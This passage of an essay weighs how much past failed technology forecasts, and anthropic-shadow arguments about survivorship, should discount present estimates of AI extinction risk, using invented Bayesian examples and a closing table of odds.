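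The successful forecasts also count for less than their number suggests. Most of the computing forecasts that came true relied on chips getting cheaper, so a long list of them is closer to one good guess than to many independent ones.

Today's warnings also come from a few sources. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) note in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that, apart from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, very little had been written on how AI might accidentally cause an existential disaster. In 2020, a thousand people convinced by those works were therefore closer to two independent witnesses than to a thousand. Few sceptical experts had written point-by-point rebuttals, so their silence was not much evidence either.

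### Forecasts that nobody could see come true

The popular argument that prophets of doom have always been wrong also relies on counting past cases. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 describes one version, in which people once feared television, coffee shops and textile machines, and the world prospered anyway. Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to the old fears about coffee.

The record could not include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. Forecasts of events that people survive, such as bankruptcies, can be recorded as correct. This looks like a good reason to ignore the record when judging forecasts of extinction.

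*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops that idea for natural disasters. It argues that estimating a disaster's rate from how often it has happened systematically underestimates the rate of disasters that kill all observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody could look back on. For events certain to wipe out humanity, the paper says we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

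In the paper's main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The chance of an eruption that people survive is therefore 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Adding the 50% chance of no eruption gives a 55% chance that people survive the period. Survivors would expect to find eruptions in 5/55 of past periods, or one in 11, but the true rate is one in two, which is 5.5 times higher.

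Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that Ćirković and colleagues left out the evidence of the observers' own survival. People who find eruptions in one period out of 11 would be extraordinarily lucky to be alive if the volcano erupted every other period.

The two effects can be compared in a made-up history of 22 periods with two eruptions, neither fatal. Among survivors, seeing just two eruptions is about 15 times more probable if the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 than if it is 1/11. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more probable if the chance is 1/11. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1, so the survivors can trust the rate they see.

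Thomas traces the mistake to a comparison with fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only big fish, so her catch is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our survival is like the size of the holes in the second net, because it limits what we could have observed and is also informative.

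Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have witnessed a fatal eruption, so she has no anthropic shadow to correct for and would estimate the rate of eruptions in the ordinary way. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows, so it is hard to see why the human's estimate should differ. Thomas expects more resistance to his claim that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people will ever exist. A second critic, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is "probably ok after all", but worries that so many clever people believe the opposite.

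Thomas's case seems the stronger one, and it helps the sceptic a little. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that "nanowar" would come before 2015 is a failed forecast like any other, and he can't excuse it by saying that nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

But counting failed prophecies still greatly exaggerates what survival shows. If fifty prophets each named a different year in the same decade, one safe decade would refute all fifty. Survival is also evidence only about dangers that people have faced. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), whose calculation Thomas defends, found that surviving this long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. No machine more capable than people existed during that time, so the record can't be used to estimate what one would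 do.

The missed dates for assemblers need no correction for survivorship, because if someone had built one by 2010, most of the people who forecast it would have lived to see it. They are the sceptic's best evidence from the 1990s, but they are evidence about when inventions arrive, not about whether they kill people.

### Discounting twice, and discounting exaggeration

A person can easily count the failed forecasts of the 1990s twice. She might start with a low prior because forecasts of this sort usually fail, and then discount a warning because it comes from a community whose forecasts usually failed. In the invented example, applying the discount of 2.67 a second time lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 0.56 and her probability to 1.1%, below the 2% she held before anybody warned her. She would be treating the community as worse than chance without any evidence that it is.

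Someone who cuts a careful researcher's 5% risk estimate because of Yudkowsky's record may be counting that record twice, since the researcher may already have adjusted for it. Some people who follow the debate start from the arguments of more worried colleagues, arrive at a fairly high number, and then lower it because they distrust the social circle those arguments came from.

The discount also shouldn't apply to arguments that a reader can check. Garfinkel's 2020 interview is a good example of how to criticise those directly. According to one classic argument, most possible goals would lead a very capable AI to do something terrible, so the AI that people build probably will. Garfinkel answered that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because engineers don't choose designs at random. This reply weakens the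 argument no matter who makes it or how accurate the Extropians' forecasts were. Garfinkel still thought that work on AI was among the most valuable that people could do, because the danger was plausible and few others were working on it.

Discounting could also encourage exaggeration. If everyone halves the numbers that worried people give, someone who believes 20% has a reason to say 40%, and people who keep giving honest numbers lose influence. Using likelihood ratios removes some of the temptation, because a 99% from someone known to say 99% about nearly everything deserves no more weight than another person's mild concern. A confident miss also counts heavily against a forecaster, as the comparison of 2% with 98% showed.

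That penalty requires a date, however, and Yudkowsky avoids giving one. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, concludes that he will never admit he was wrong. But a listener could assume the timing herself, for example by spreading a 99% forecast of doom evenly over the next thirty years. The probability of ten safe years on that forecast is 67%, so living through them would cut its odds by a third relative to a forecast of no disaster. Yudkowsky might object to the thirty years, but he could then give a better number.

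### Hopes and fears

Sceptics of doom often forget that the failures of the 1990s count against forecasts of abundance too. The essayist Freddie deBoer is more consistent and doubts both. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he writes that people must resist the temptation to think they live in a privileged time, and he calls the hunger for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". He may be right about the emotion. But as with the Mormon archaeologists, a suspect motive can only take away the support that a believer's word gave to a claim. The probability of a cure for ageing still depends on the medical evidence.

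Most hopeful and fearful forecasts share a first step, the arrival of transformative AI. Suppose an accelerationist gives this a 40% chance by some date. He thinks that, if it arrives, there is a 60% chance of great abundance and a 10% chance of human extinction. That makes 24% for abundance and 4% for extinction. Then he accepts that the missed dates of the 1990s should reduce his odds of arrival by the same factor of 2.67 as before. The 40% becomes 20%, so abundance falls to 12% and extinction to 2%. (These numbers are invented too.)

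Both probabilities have halved, so abundance is still six times as likely as extinction. The failed forecasts therefore give him no reason to worry less about extinction relative to the benefits he hopes for. They do make the whole subject less urgent, which supports the normal-technology camp against everyone else.

Beyond that first step, the record counts slightly more against optimistic forecasts than pessimistic ones. Forecasts of longer lives have missed their dates, while the warnings about arsenals of tiny machines were conditional and nobody has been able to test them. Wishful thinking also explains a hopeful error more easily than a fearful one. But people can enjoy believing that they alone see a danger, and some now earn their living from it, so the difference in motive is too small to exempt the pessimists.

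### What each side can defend

The largest reasonable discount is to set the likelihood ratio of the community's opinion at 1, which means treating its confidence as no evidence either way. The argument for doing so is that these people and their successors tend to expect dramatic change whether or not it is coming. That is a defensible way to treat anyone whose belief in AI doom rests mainly on Yudkowsky's. A ratio below 1 would require evidence that the community does worse than chance, and neither its missed dates nor its odd enthusiasms show that.

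There are good arguments for only a small discount. The clearest failures were about chemistry and medicine, they amount to perhaps three independent cases, and they concern when technologies arrive much more than what happens afterward. Someone persuaded by these arguments might lower the ratio in the invented example only from 4 to 3. Refusing any discount is harder to justify, because at least one leading forecaster was very confident and wrong, then kept trusting his intuitions about timing in much the same way.

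The table below shows how much that disagreement matters. Each figure includes the independent evidence, with a ratio of 5, and the top and bottom rows start from the ends of Freitas-Groff's range.

| Starting estimate of extinction | Small discount (ratio 3) | Largest discount (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 23% | 9% |
| 1 in 6 | 75% | 50% |

The dispute over the 1990s changes the odds by a factor of three, while the choice of starting estimate changes them by a factor of 2,000. A sceptic at 0.05% and a pessimist at 75% could agree on everything about the Extropians and still disagree about AI risk almost as much as before.
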